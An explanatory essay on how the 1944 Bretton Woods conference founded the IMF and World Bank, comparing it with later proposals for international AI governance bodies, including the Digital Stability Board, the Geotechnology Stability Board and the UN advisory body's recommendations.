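# Bretton Woods as a model for founding international AI institutions

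## How the IMF and World Bank were founded in 1944

The Bretton Woods conference, formally the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference, met in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944. Delegates from 44 governments agreed on the charters of two permanent institutions, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which became the World Bank. Writers at think tanks and elsewhere now propose the conference as a model for founding international AI institutions.

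### Money between the wars

The planners of the 1940s could learn from a recent failure. After the First World War, governments stabilised their currencies without coordination, some at too high a value and others at too low. *Features of the Plans* (Riddle, 1943), a study for the American National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the consequences. One country's devaluation, which made its exports cheaper by lowering the value of its currency against others, could set off devaluations elsewhere. Countries in difficulty imposed exchange controls, which limit who may buy foreign currency and for what, and other countries sometimes retaliated. Foreign lending hid the imbalances for some years, but the borrowing countries came to depend on a constant inflow of new loans.

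Few experts wanted to restore the gold standard, which fixed each currency to a weight of gold. Under that system, a country that ran a deficit with the rest of the world had to shrink its economy until its accounts balanced. Britain returned to gold in 1925 and left it in 1931. Ikenberry (1993) recounts in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* that by the mid-1930s, British economists blamed the return to gold for misery at home and associated leaving it with recovery.

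The wartime talks between Britain and the United States at first deadlocked over trade. The US State Department wanted free trade, while the British cabinet wanted to protect full employment and was ready to keep imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire, to do so. Treasury officials on both sides then moved the discussion from trade to money. They already agreed that exchange rates should be stable but adjustable by international agreement, that a common reserve should help countries through short-term deficits, and that neither arrangement should force a government to create unemployment.

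Ikenberry bases a larger argument on this change of subject. He thinks American power explains why the post-war economy was open rather than divided into blocs, but that many kinds of open system would have served American interests. In his account, a small group of economists, many influenced by John Maynard Keynes, chose the one that both governments could accept. He notes that Richard Gardner, whose history of the negotiations he calls definitive, puts more weight on the clash of national interests. The rival drafts give some support to both views, because they share most of their aims but differ sharply over who would pay and who would decide.

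### The Keynes and White drafts

Keynes, then at the British Treasury, was circulating a first draft there on 8 September 1941, according to the documents volume of the IMF's official history (1996). That December, US Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau told Harry Dexter White, a Treasury official, to prepare a memorandum on a stabilisation fund for the Allies. White drafted plans for a fund and a bank. The US Treasury described them as bold and unorthodox in the covering memorandum it sent with them to other agencies for study, according to Goldenweiser's report to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, *Conference on International Stabilisation Fund and Bank*.

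Keynes wanted a bank for central banks. *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* (Keynes, 1942), in the version that the British embassy sent to Washington, proposed that every central bank keep an account with the Union in a new unit called bancor. Members would pay nothing in. A country that bought more abroad than it sold would run an overdraft, up to a limit called its quota, and a country with a surplus would build up a credit. Because credits could move between accounts but never leave the system, the Union could always honour its obligations.

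Keynes wanted to put pressure on surplus countries as well as debtors. A member would pay 1% a year on the part of its average balance above a quarter of its quota, and another 1% on the part above half, whether the balance was a debt or a credit. A country with a quota of $1 billion and an average balance of $600 million would pay $3.5 million plus $1 million, or $4.5 million a year. However, the Union's board could require a heavy debtor to devalue or surrender gold, while a heavy creditor only had to discuss remedies and made the final decision itself.

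White's fund would own assets from the start. Members would subscribe at least $5 billion in gold, currencies and securities, and the fund would sell one member's currency to another that needed it. This difference from Keynes's plan mattered most to the United States, which was likely to be everyone else's creditor. Riddle calculated that quotas under the Keynes plan would total about $30 billion if all but the enemy countries joined. If every other member overdrew to its limit and only the United States was in credit, the United States would have supplied nearly $26 billion. Riddle did not expect that to happen, though he thought half that amount was possible after some years. Under White's plan, a country with a quota of $2 billion had to contribute $2 billion and could choose whether to provide more.

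The plans differed along the same lines on control. Keynes based quotas and votes on pre-war trade, which would have given the United Kingdom about 16% of the votes, the whole British Empire 35% and the United States 14%. White based them on a formula that included gold holdings and national income, and capped any one country's share of the votes at 20%. A country at the cap could still block a change in the gold value of the fund's unit of account, because that needed 85% of the votes. *Post-War Trade* (1943), in the Greymouth Evening Star, carried a report by a *New York Times* correspondent who identified this apportionment of control as the most conspicuous difference between the plans.

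Keynes proposed that Britain and the United States design the Union and then invite Russia and perhaps others to join them as founders, which would avoid the "delays and confused counsels of an international conference". He doubted that governments would ever work out a comprehensive scheme except through "a single act of creation", in the unity and hope that victory would bring. This is an early statement of the idea of a founding moment, meaning a short period, usually after a war or crisis, in which governments agree the charter of a lasting institution.

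### From the drafts to the conference

The two treasuries published their plans in April 1943. Canadian experts offered a third in July, similar to White's in design but with a capital of $8 billion. Time magazine counted more than a hundred experts from 34 nations in the talks that led to a joint statement on 21 April 1944. The statement described a fund of about $8 billion and kept White's principle of subscribed capital. *Outline of Principal Points To Be Covered in Discussion*, an American briefing paper, said that no government was formally committed but that all were in practice, except that Congress could still refuse to ratify.

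President Roosevelt sent the invitations in late May. Delegates did not need the power to bind their governments, and the New Zealand Delegation's *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference* (1944), a report to that country's parliament, stressed that attending created no obligation to join anything. Klyausova's *Bretton-Woods Conference* (2016) counts more than 730 delegates. They worked in three commissions. White chaired the one on the Fund, Keynes the one on the Bank, and Eduardo Suárez of Mexico the one on other forms of financial cooperation. Each country had one vote in each commission, and commission decisions needed the full conference's approval.

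The results show how much preparation mattered. White's and Keynes's commissions started with published drafts and finished with complete charters. Suárez's commission had no such groundwork. According to the New Zealand Delegation, it received fifteen proposals after the conference opened and produced only recommendations: that interested countries study the monetary use of silver further, that members seek agreement on trade barriers and commodity prices, that governments act together on looted property, and that they close the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own institution, as soon as possible. The bank was never closed. An Australian motion for a joint pledge to maintain high employment failed, apparently because many delegates considered employment an economic subject rather than a financial one. Three weeks was enough time to finish two charters that experts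 had been drafting for almost three years, but too little to start a third.

Delegates bargained hard over quotas. Most countries wanted a larger quota in the Fund, because it determined how much they could borrow, and a smaller one in the Bank, because there it determined how much they might have to pay.

### What members gave and what they received

The Fund provided short-term financing. Under the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference's *Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944), each member paid its quota partly in gold and the rest in its own currency. The gold portion was 25% of the quota or 10% of the member's official holdings of gold and dollars, whichever was smaller. In return, the member could use more of its own currency to buy other members' currencies from the Fund. The Fund's holdings of the member's currency could rise by no more than 25% of its quota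 in a year, and could never exceed 200% of its quota.

A country with a quota of $100 million might pay $25 million in gold and the other $75 million in its own currency. The Fund could accept another $125 million of that currency, so the country could draw $25 million a year for five years. Interest rose with the size and age of the debt, to discourage members from relying on the Fund for long.

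Members also gave up some freedom. Each declared a par value for its currency in gold or US dollars and kept everyday exchange dealings within 1% of parity. It could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the charter did not define. The Fund could not object if a member's changes totaled no more than 10% of the original value. For changes of up to a further 10%, the Fund had to answer within 72 hours if the member asked, and it could take longer over anything larger. After a transitional period, members could no longer restrict payments for trade, though they could still control movements of capital. They had to give the Fund data on gold reserves, trade, the balance of payments, national income and prices, but not in enough detail to reveal the affairs of individuals or companies. Any member could withdraw immediately by giving written notice.

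The Fund's charter left out the charges Keynes had proposed for surplus countries and instead included a clause on scarce currencies. If demand for one member's currency threatened to exhaust the Fund's supply, the Fund would ration it and other members could restrict dealings in it. The clause put some pressure on a country with a large surplus, but only after the Fund had begun to run short of that country's currency.

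The Bank provided long-term capital for rebuilding after the war and for development. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* (1944), it had an authorised capital of $10 billion, of which the countries at the conference were to subscribe $9.1 billion. Members put up only 20% of their subscriptions for the Bank's operations, 2% in gold or dollars and 18% in their own currencies. They owed the other 80% only if the Bank needed it to meet its own debts and guarantees. This let the Bank borrow from private investors on its members' credit and lend the money on. Its loans were normally for specific projects, and only for borrowers who could not get reasonable terms elsewhere. If the borrower was not a government, the government or central bank of its country had to guarantee the loan. Only members of the Fund could join the Bank.

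### Counting the votes

Every member of the Fund received 250 votes, plus one for each $100,000 of its quota. The quotas in the charter's schedule total $8.8 billion for 44 countries, which makes 99,000 votes in all. The United States, with a quota of $2.75 billion, had 27,750 votes, or 28.0% of the total, the same share that the New Zealand Delegation reported at the time.

| Country | Quota ($ million) | Share of quotas | Votes | Share of votes |
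|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 31.3% | 27,750 | 28.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1,300 | 14.8% | 13,250 | 13.4% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 13.6% | 12,250 | 12.4% |
| China | 550 | 6.3% | 5,750 | 5.8% |
| France | 450 | 5.1% | 4,750 | 4.8% |
| India | 400 | 4.5% | 4,250 | 4.3% |
| New Zealand | 50 | 0.6% | 750 | 0.8% |
| Panama | 0.5 | 0.006% | 255 | 0.3% |
| All 44 countries | 8,800 | 100% | 99,000 | 100% |

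The basic votes greatly increased the smallest members' share of votes relative to their quotas but gave them almost no practical influence. Panama's share of votes was about 45 times its share of quotas, but it was still only a quarter of one percent of the total.

Most IMF decisions needed a simple majority of votes cast, which the United States could not reach alone. Changing quotas required four-fifths of all votes, and amending the charter required both four-fifths of all votes and the consent of three-fifths of the members. The United States could block either with its 28%, as could Britain and the rest of the Empire if they voted together, with about 25%. Changing all par values uniformly required approval from every country with at least 10% of the quotas, which on the 1944 figures meant the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. When the Fund voted on relaxing its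 lending conditions or cutting off a borrower, members gained votes if others had bought their currencies and lost votes if they had drawn on the Fund. The five largest members each appointed an executive director, and the head office had to be in the country with the largest quota.

### Ratification and the Soviet refusal

The Fund's charter would take effect when governments holding 65% of the quotas had accepted it. The 43 countries other than the United States held just under 69%, so the Fund could legally have opened without it, but only if no other large country stayed out. In practice, the Fund's opening depended on Congress, which passed the Bretton Woods Agreements Act in July 1945. Ikenberry attributes its passage to the charter's position midway between laissez-faire and state intervention, which let politicians of quite different views support it. The IMF and World Bank agreements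 both entered into force on 27 December 1945. According to the IMF's official history, ratifications by 29 countries brought the Fund into being.

The Soviet Union did not join by the deadline at the end of 1945. It had negotiated over the Fund from early 1944, won American counter-proposals on points such as a smaller gold payment for war-devastated countries, and signed the conference's Final Act. *The Economic Roots of the Cold War* (Minkova, 2018) uses Soviet archives to trace what happened next. A government commission finished its work on 27 November 1945 and recommended joining before the deadline. On 29 December the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the American ambassador that his government could not sign for the time being and needed to study the matter further.

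Historians with access to the Soviet documents agree that the experts favoured membership and that the leadership overruled them, but they differ somewhat over why. Pechatnov (2017), in *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference*, points to the Kremlin's Cold War calculations. Minkova thinks Moscow was holding back its signature to obtain a large American loan, since it had asked for $6 billion in January 1945 and still had no answer. She concedes that nobody has proved this, but later events fit it quite well. A Soviet observer attended the first meeting of the Fund's governors in March 1946, where they kept the original terms of entry open until the end of that year. In May 1946 Moscow was still instructing its negotiators to offer membership in exchange for a loan and a settlement of wartime debts. On this account, Moscow meant only to postpone joining, but the postponement became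 permanent as relations with Washington broke down.

### What did not go to plan

British and American officials had deadlocked over trade during the war, and the conference left the subject to later negotiations. Fifty-three countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization in March 1948, but the United States never ratified it, so most of the other signatories did not either. Governments relied instead on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a more modest arrangement for lowering tariffs.

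Europe's recovery did not follow the 1944 design either. The Fund's charter ruled out lending for relief or reconstruction. Riddle had doubted in 1943 that anyone could separate such lending from other lending, since a ruined country runs a deficit because it needs more goods than it can pay for. When Europe ran short of foreign currency in 1947, the Fund hesitated to lend because it feared exhausting its resources, as Matthew Hamilton relates in an October 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The United States instead launched the Marshall Plan, its own programme of aid to Western Europe. In 1950 Western European governments set up the European Payments Union, which moved them towards convertible currencies while protecting their industries from outside competition.

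Those countries did not let holders convert their currencies freely for trade and other current payments until the late 1950s, although this was the central obligation that members had accepted in 1944. The charter provided for a transition, which lasted more than a decade, and required any member still restricting payments after five years to consult the Fund annually.

### Four meanings of Bretton Woods

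Historians disagree about when Bretton Woods existed because the outcome differed so much from the plan. The first major study concluded that it had ended by 1949. A leading current scholar dates its start to the late 1950s, and others date its end to 1971, when President Nixon stopped converting dollars into gold. Hamilton traces the disagreement to four definitions of the term, and a proposal to repeat Bretton Woods means something different under each.

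Most simply, "Bretton Woods" means two institutions, the IMF and the World Bank. In this sense it is still largely intact, and repeating it means writing a charter and opening an office. Even this definition has an uncertain boundary, because many people also include the trade regime, which the conference did not create.

Others use "Bretton Woods" to mean a bargain between trade and finance. The political scientist Eric Helleiner, as Hamilton reports, stresses that governments could reopen trade because the agreement let them limit cross-border capital flows. On this view, Bretton Woods lasted as long as governments agreed on those limits, and a successor would need a comparable exchange, in which states accept common rules in one field because they keep control in another.

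Bretton Woods can also be defined more broadly, as the idea that international rules should leave governments free to pursue full employment and social welfare at home, and that governments able to do so would keep supporting the rules. No single organisation embodies this idea, so anyone who wants to repeat Bretton Woods in this sense has to start with a shared purpose and may need several institutions to serve it.

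Under the last definition, Bretton Woods was an ambition that governments never realised. The dollar took the role Keynes had intended for an international currency, surplus countries avoided the obligations he had planned for them, and the trade organisation never opened. Anyone who holds this view will want to know why a second attempt would go better.

Hamilton advises reformers to aim for a common orientation among many institutions rather than one particular arrangement. His reason is that even at the height of its economic power, the United States needed the Marshall Plan, the tariff agreement and the European Payments Union to achieve the goals of the two 1944 charters.

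## The proposals for a Bretton Woods for digital technology and AI

Calls for a "new Bretton Woods moment" are common in arguments about the world economy. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Hamilton cites such calls by senior US officials, leading figures from developing countries and the heads of the UN and the IMF. Since 2018, writers have also applied the phrase to data, digital technology and AI.

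Almost all the proposals for a Bretton Woods for digital technology and AI borrow the founding moment of 1944 but not the institutional design, which included a treaty, subscribed capital and votes tied to quotas. The most detailed proposals base their design on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of major economies set up in 2009 to monitor risks to the world financial system.

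### Balsillie's call for a second gathering

Jim Balsillie, a co-founder of BlackBerry, made an early call for a new Bretton Woods in a speech to an IMF forum in Washington on 20 November 2018. *Why We Need a Second Bretton Woods Gathering* (Balsillie, 2018) argues that trade rules written for physical goods work badly for data and intellectual property. Opening markets to goods increases competition and spreads the gains, but digital products cost almost nothing to copy, so one firm tends to take nearly everything in an open market. Balsillie noted that intangible assets had grown from 16% of the value of the S&P 500 companies in 1976 to almost 90%.

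Governments had responded in incompatible ways. The United States pushed for open data flows, which favoured its own companies, while China kept foreign platforms out and the European Union relied on regulation. Balsillie wanted every country to be able to protect its security, its citizens' privacy and its share of the gains, and he thought older trade commitments made this harder. He asked the IMF to bring its members together to agree on a new framework, but he did not propose an organisation or say what powers one should have. His aim resembles the broader idea of Bretton Woods that Hamilton describes, in which international rules leave governments room for their own social policies.

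The next month, Metaviews' *The Future of Global Governance*, a sympathetic reply, raised the problem of public consent. It argued that nobody in 1944 expected citizens to take part, whereas governments now face voters who distrust global institutions and can organise against them online. This overstates the contrast a little, since the drafts were public before the conference and Congress had to approve the result. But legislators in 1945 had a complete charter to vote on, whereas Balsillie had proposed only that a meeting be held.

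### Fay's Digital Stability Board

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank that Balsillie founded, supplied the institutional detail. Robert Fay, who ran its work on the digital economy, had held senior posts at the Bank of Canada. In a 2019 article that the Global Solutions Initiative republished, he compared technology companies with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. A few very large firms dominated both industries, outsiders could not see into their operations, and governments regulated them lightly. He expected the misuse of big data and AI to do far more damage than the banks had.

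Fay proposed a digital stability board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), that would take its mandate from world leaders and coordinate principles and standards for data and AI. He mentioned Bretton Woods only at the end of the article, where he called creating such a body "the Bretton Woods moment for the 21st century". He wanted governments to act before a crisis, whereas they had founded both of his precedents during one, the IMF in a world war and the FSB in a banking collapse.

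The COVID-19 pandemic then seemed to provide the crisis. In April 2020, Project Syndicate published *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods* (Owen and Medhora 2020). Owen and Medhora observed that governments were underwriting businesses and regulating personal behaviour in ways that had recently been unthinkable. They wrote that the leaders of 1944 had laid the foundation for more than 70 years of global governance, and that governments should pick up where those leaders left off. Rohinton Medhora was then CIGI's president, so the early proposals come largely from one circle of people.

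That October, Fay presented the board to a meeting at the UN's trade and development body (*Speaking points at UNCTAD*, 2020). He estimated that about 2 billion people lived in the American, European and Chinese data "realms" and close to 6 billion lived outside them, with little say over the rules. He thought the International Grand Committee, an informal group of parliamentarians from countries as varied as Argentina, Morocco, Singapore and the United Kingdom, could give the board a political base. The parliamentarians could build support for it, though they could not commit their governments to it.

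Fay and Medhora set out the fullest version in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021), written for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. They wanted the G20 to create the board. A plenary would meet at least once a year to set objectives and expected results. Governments, regulators, standard-setting bodies, civil society and the platforms would form working groups, which would report to the plenary and ultimately to the G20.

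The working groups would coordinate standards and policies on privacy, algorithmic accountability, disinformation, competition and election integrity. The board would monitor whether governments and companies followed them. Some of its findings would feed into existing reviews, such as the IMF's and World Bank's assessments of individual countries, and the platforms would undergo peer review. The board would also publish an annual report on digital risks and opportunities. Fay and Medhora suggested starting with a working group on technical standards, because several organisations were already writing them without coordinating.

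The board's risk assessments would require much more from companies. Fay and Medhora wrote that the board would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms to find weaknesses in the digital economy. They expected the platforms to resist, but argued that regulators of banks and medicines already had similar access.

The FSB has no treaty, but its members include central banks and supervisors with legal authority over banks at home. Fay and Medhora count the lack of a treaty in its favour, because the FSB managed a vast reform of financial regulation without one and against powerful opposition. A digital board could work the same way only if its members had comparable authority over platforms. Fay and Medhora described the rules on social media content and taxation as a patchwork, inadequate where they existed at all.

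A digital board would need information about the affairs of individual companies. The IMF's charter offers no precedent for this, because it did not require members to disclose such information.

Fay and Medhora used Bretton Woods to argue that governments should make a new agreement, and modelled the board it would create on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). They did not propose that members subscribe capital or receive quotas. This makes their proposed board much easier to found, because G20 leaders could announce it at a summit without any legislature ratifying a treaty, but also easier to ignore. Fay and Medhora criticised the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, as a "talk shop" whose recommendations no country had to follow. The G20 gave the FSB a broader mandate, a steering committee and a larger secretariat, but did not establish it by treaty.

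In *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems*, a report for the European think tank CERRE, Lamy and Liebhaberg also recommend that the G20 create a Digital Stability Board that would report to it.

### Trade rules, and a case against a global institution

Other writers used the phrase for rules on digital trade. Ravi Menon, the head of Singapore's central bank, suggested a "Digital Bretton Woods" in 2020, according to IIF (2021), a paper by the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms. It would cover trade in digital services and data localisation laws, which require companies to keep data inside a country. A South China Morning Post article from about 2022 called for a "Bretton Woods for data" that would lead to an organisation to set rules and handle disputes.

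Both ideas resemble the World Trade Organization (WTO) more than the IMF or the World Bank. The proposals are named after Bretton Woods, but that conference did not create an institution like the WTO.

In *Do We Need a Digital Bretton Woods?*, Burwell (2022) rejected the idea of a global institution. She argued that it would take years to negotiate and would probably be too rigid for an economy that changes so quickly. She also cited the WTO as a warning, because it had admitted countries that questioned its basic principles and then proved too weak to make them comply. She preferred a network of binding and voluntary agreements among democracies, with different members in each. A core group might later become more organised.

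Burwell wanted governments to build on existing agreements such as the Declaration on the Future of the Internet, which sixty countries had endorsed in April 2022. She advised them to develop ways of measuring whether signatories kept its principles before recruiting more. She expected the United States and the EU to settle their own differences first. Keynes had also wanted two powers to begin alone, but he would then have invited Russia. Burwell would admit only governments that accepted democratic principles for the internet, which might make agreement easier but would leave China outside the rules.

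### Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board

By 2023, attention had moved from platforms to AI models. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, proposed at least three new arrangements. A scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would establish the facts about AI. The United States and China would limit the spread of dangerous systems, perhaps with a third party to monitor chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would respond to crises.

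They called their approach "technoprudentialism", after the macroprudential work through which the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements and the IMF try to protect the financial system as a whole without stifling growth. They mentioned the IMF only for this role and did not call for a new Bretton Woods. They criticised the usual method of "compromises over rules hashed out by political leaders sitting around a table", which fairly describes the 1944 conference. Because a few companies control the technology, they wanted those companies to attend summits and sign agreements, with governments keeping the final veto.

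Bremmer and Suleyman's board would have more power than Fay's. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could remove it or direct national authorities to do so. They also insisted that the rules apply everywhere, because a single uncontrolled system could cause enormous harm.

| | IMF under its 1944 charter | Digital Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
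| Founding act | Treaty | G20 decision | Left open |
| Members' contributions | Quotas totalling $8.8 billion | None specified | Pooled expertise and resources, no amounts given |
| Voting | Mostly by quota | Not specified | Not specified |
| Information | National statistics | Platforms' data and algorithms | Access to key AI models for regulators and other authorities |
| Strongest power | Refusing or limiting loans | Peer review and public reporting | Ordering the removal of a model |

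These powers fit poorly with the model Bremmer and Suleyman chose, the FSB, which assesses risks and coordinates national authorities. A board that could give those authorities orders would need a stronger legal basis, probably a treaty or matching laws in each member country. Bremmer and Suleyman said the board's authority would be "rooted in government support" but did not explain how governments would grant it. Their demand for universal coverage makes this authority harder to establish, since the countries least willing to take orders could stay out.

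Maas and Villalobos give some reasons why a treaty might be hard to get. Their 2023 review, *International AI Institutions*, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, including Bremmer and Suleyman's. They warn that analogies with decades-old organisations often underestimate how much international politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend or adapt existing rules and bodies, and the United States has shifted towards agreements that are not legally binding. These trends favour a body like the FSB over one like the IMF, but make it less likely that such a body could order anyone to remove a model.

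### From data to algorithms

Some of the more recent calls are much less specific. Bindra (2025), in *The 2026 Impact Summit Could Become the Bretton Woods of AI*, hoped that India would use the AI summit in New Delhi to establish how AI should serve people. He borrowed the idea of a historic meeting from Bretton Woods.

In *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, November 2025), Gundani suggested that future stability might require a "Bretton Woods for algorithms" based on transparency, accountability and evidence. She wanted countries to adopt compatible standards and exchange data they could trust, but did not say what body would oversee this, who would convene it or what it could enforce. She was writing about the IMF and World Bank annual meetings, particularly a lecture there by Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam.

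The phrase is Gundani's own, and Tharman's lecture *An Era of Possibility* (2025) gives it only limited support. Tharman called AI probably the most complex collective action problem the world faces. He asked for an independent scientific panel like the IPCC, and for coalitions of countries to start work on AI safety without waiting for a global agreement. He thought the United States and China would share an interest in avoiding conflicts set off by AI and in equivalent standards for its use in health care and transport.

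Tharman mentioned Bretton Woods only at the end, as evidence that crises can lead to new forms of cooperation. He then called today's challenge "different, and more complex". He said the open world order was eroding steadily, without a sudden collapse or a world war, and that the transition to a world with several major powers would probably be long. He offered coalitions as a way to make progress during that transition, and did not call for a founding conference.

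Another argument appeals to American self-interest. Multilateral institutions have helped the United States build influence since 1944, so a US government that wants to dominate AI has a reason to found another. It does not follow that American leadership would be good by default, and other governments would need their own reasons to join.

### Lending, pooled finance and surveillance

Few proposals copy what the IMF and the World Bank do, and recent plans for AI institutions often use other models. A November 2025 article for the World Economic Forum (2025) proposed a "digital World Trade Organization for algorithms", with common technical standards and room for each country's own regulations. OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited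 aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency when he described an international body in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even Ana Palacio, a former general counsel of the World Bank Group, took the Paris climate treaty as her model in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026).

Scholars show a similar preference. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents they use for international AI institutions, including the IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN, arms control agreements and financial standard-setters. It does not list the IMF or the World Bank.

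Fay and Medhora's plan for monitoring and peer review is the closest counterpart to IMF surveillance, the regular review of members' economic policies. The IMF also publishes an AI Preparedness Index, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary describes as a tool to help countries judge whether they are ready to benefit from AI. But a country could score high on readiness and still develop or use AI recklessly.

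No prominent proposal includes an equivalent of the IMF's emergency lending. Bremmer and Suleyman's proposed board comes closest, because it would pool expertise and resources to respond to AI crises. But an IMF member could work out from its quota how much it might draw and how quickly. A comparable AI fund would have to keep something countries need in an emergency available, such as money, security experts or spare computing power, and decide in advance how much each member could claim.

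A newspaper column from Pakistan contains a clearer parallel to the World Bank's pooled finance. In *The World Needs a Digital Bretton Woods*, Shirazi (2026) suggested a global fund to give developing economies access to compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). He also suggested shared research facilities, cooperatives for open-source models and a charter guaranteeing each state's control over its data. His aim was to keep poorer countries from depending on foreign systems for services such as health care and disaster response.

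Shirazi did not say who would convene the founders, how much they would contribute or whether the fund would make grants or loans. The World Bank's charter settled such financial questions in detail. Shirazi also wanted poorer countries to have a real voice and opposed any arrangement that favoured the technologically wealthy. In 1944, the largest contributors got the most votes in return. A compute fund would depend on the countries and companies that own most of the chips, but Shirazi's proposal gives them no comparable reason to contribute.

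## What the UN advisory body recommended and what has been founded since

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB) to recommend how the world should govern AI. More than 2,000 people had been nominated, and the 39 members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Members served in a personal capacity, and one of two co-rapporteurs was Ian Bremmer, who had just proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board with Mustafa Suleyman.

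The terms of reference for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB) allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency, and required it to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its final report, discusses an agency at some length but does not recommend one.

### Why HLAB did not recommend an agency

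HLAB concluded from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Member states also had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some commenters on its 2023 interim report added that governments would have to accept treaty obligations before an agency had anything to enforce. The planners of 1944 avoided this difficulty because the IMF's charter both set out the obligations and created the organisation that would apply them.

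The members also limited themselves to what governments could realistically achieve within a year. They thought it impossible and undesirable to govern every aspect of AI globally, because states have different interests and priorities.

This was partly a judgement about politics, and some of the organisations HLAB consulted disagreed with it. They wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it.

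A survey that the UN ran for HLAB in May 2024 helps explain the caution. It asked 348 experts from 68 countries about 14 kinds of harm. Damage to the integrity of information, for example through disinformation, concerned 78% of them. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own. An agency with inspectors would be better suited to dealing with such actions than with damage to the integrity of information.

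HLAB was more concerned that so few countries had any say. It looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. A forum open to every government would address that problem directly and cost much less than an agency.

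### Seven lighter recommendations

HLAB made seven recommendations, two of which have since led to new UN bodies. One was to create an independent scientific panel that would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks, with shorter reports as new dangers emerged. The other was to start a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, where governments could compare their rules and voluntarily share information about serious incidents.

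HLAB also wanted a standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and a network of training centres to share expertise, data and compute. A global fund would help countries that could not afford these things. A data framework would set common principles and model contracts for the data used to train AI. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

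None of these bodies could give orders to governments or companies. HLAB described the arrangement as a network with "light and agile support", and most of it could start without a treaty.

### When HLAB would reconsider

HLAB left the question of an agency open. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, it wrote, governments might need a stronger institution. It suggested some possible thresholds:

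- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which HLAB said was not present in the systems of 2024

An agency founded at that point could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations, and coordinate emergency responses.

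These thresholds are much vaguer than the share of quotas needed to bring the IMF's charter into force, which anyone could add up. HLAB did not say how to measure its thresholds or who would decide that the world had crossed one. It suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and it left any decision to member states. It also recognised that waiting was dangerous, because AI systems are so fast and opaque that a response to a visible threat might come too late.

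The first threshold requires only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, so it may already have been met. In June 2026 the UN's new scientific panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", as Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. But crossing a threshold does not start any procedure under HLAB's scheme, so governments would still have to agree to negotiate.

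### The precedents HLAB chose

HLAB came close to the idea of a founding moment in one passage, though it did not suggest that governments hold a founding conference. It observed that the world wars had led to the modern international system, and that ever more powerful weapons had led to regimes that limit their spread. It used this history to argue that governments might one day accept more than they would in 2024.

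The phrase "Bretton Woods" does not appear in the report, and HLAB did not treat the IMF or the World Bank as a model for governing AI. It mentioned them only in passing. It cited an IMF staff paper on jobs, reproduced a chart from the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation and listed a World Bank summit among its consultations. It also named both institutions in a footnote about a survey of UN entities and described a World Bank fund as an example of existing finance.

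Its models came from elsewhere, and it drew four lessons from them:

| Lesson | Precedents |
|---|---|
| Governments need a shared scientific understanding before they can agree on policy | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Governments and industry can write strong standards together | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
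| Severe risks need international monitoring | The Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Countries need access to research resources and their benefits | The physics laboratory CERN and the IAEA |

HLAB found limits in several of these comparisons. Under the IAEA's bargain, states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to build weapons with it. That bargain depends on weapons being expensive to make and hard to hide, and HLAB expected AI weapons to be neither. Unlike aviation, general-purpose AI has no easy dividing line between civil and military uses.

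Two of the precedents, the FATF and the FSB, are financial bodies that were not founded by treaty. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its members review one another's compliance. The FSB is also the model for the Digital Stability Board and for Bremmer and Suleyman's board, but HLAB did not propose an equivalent for AI. HLAB could also have used the IMF as a precedent, since its list of functions for AI governance includes reporting and peer review, which resemble IMF surveillance.

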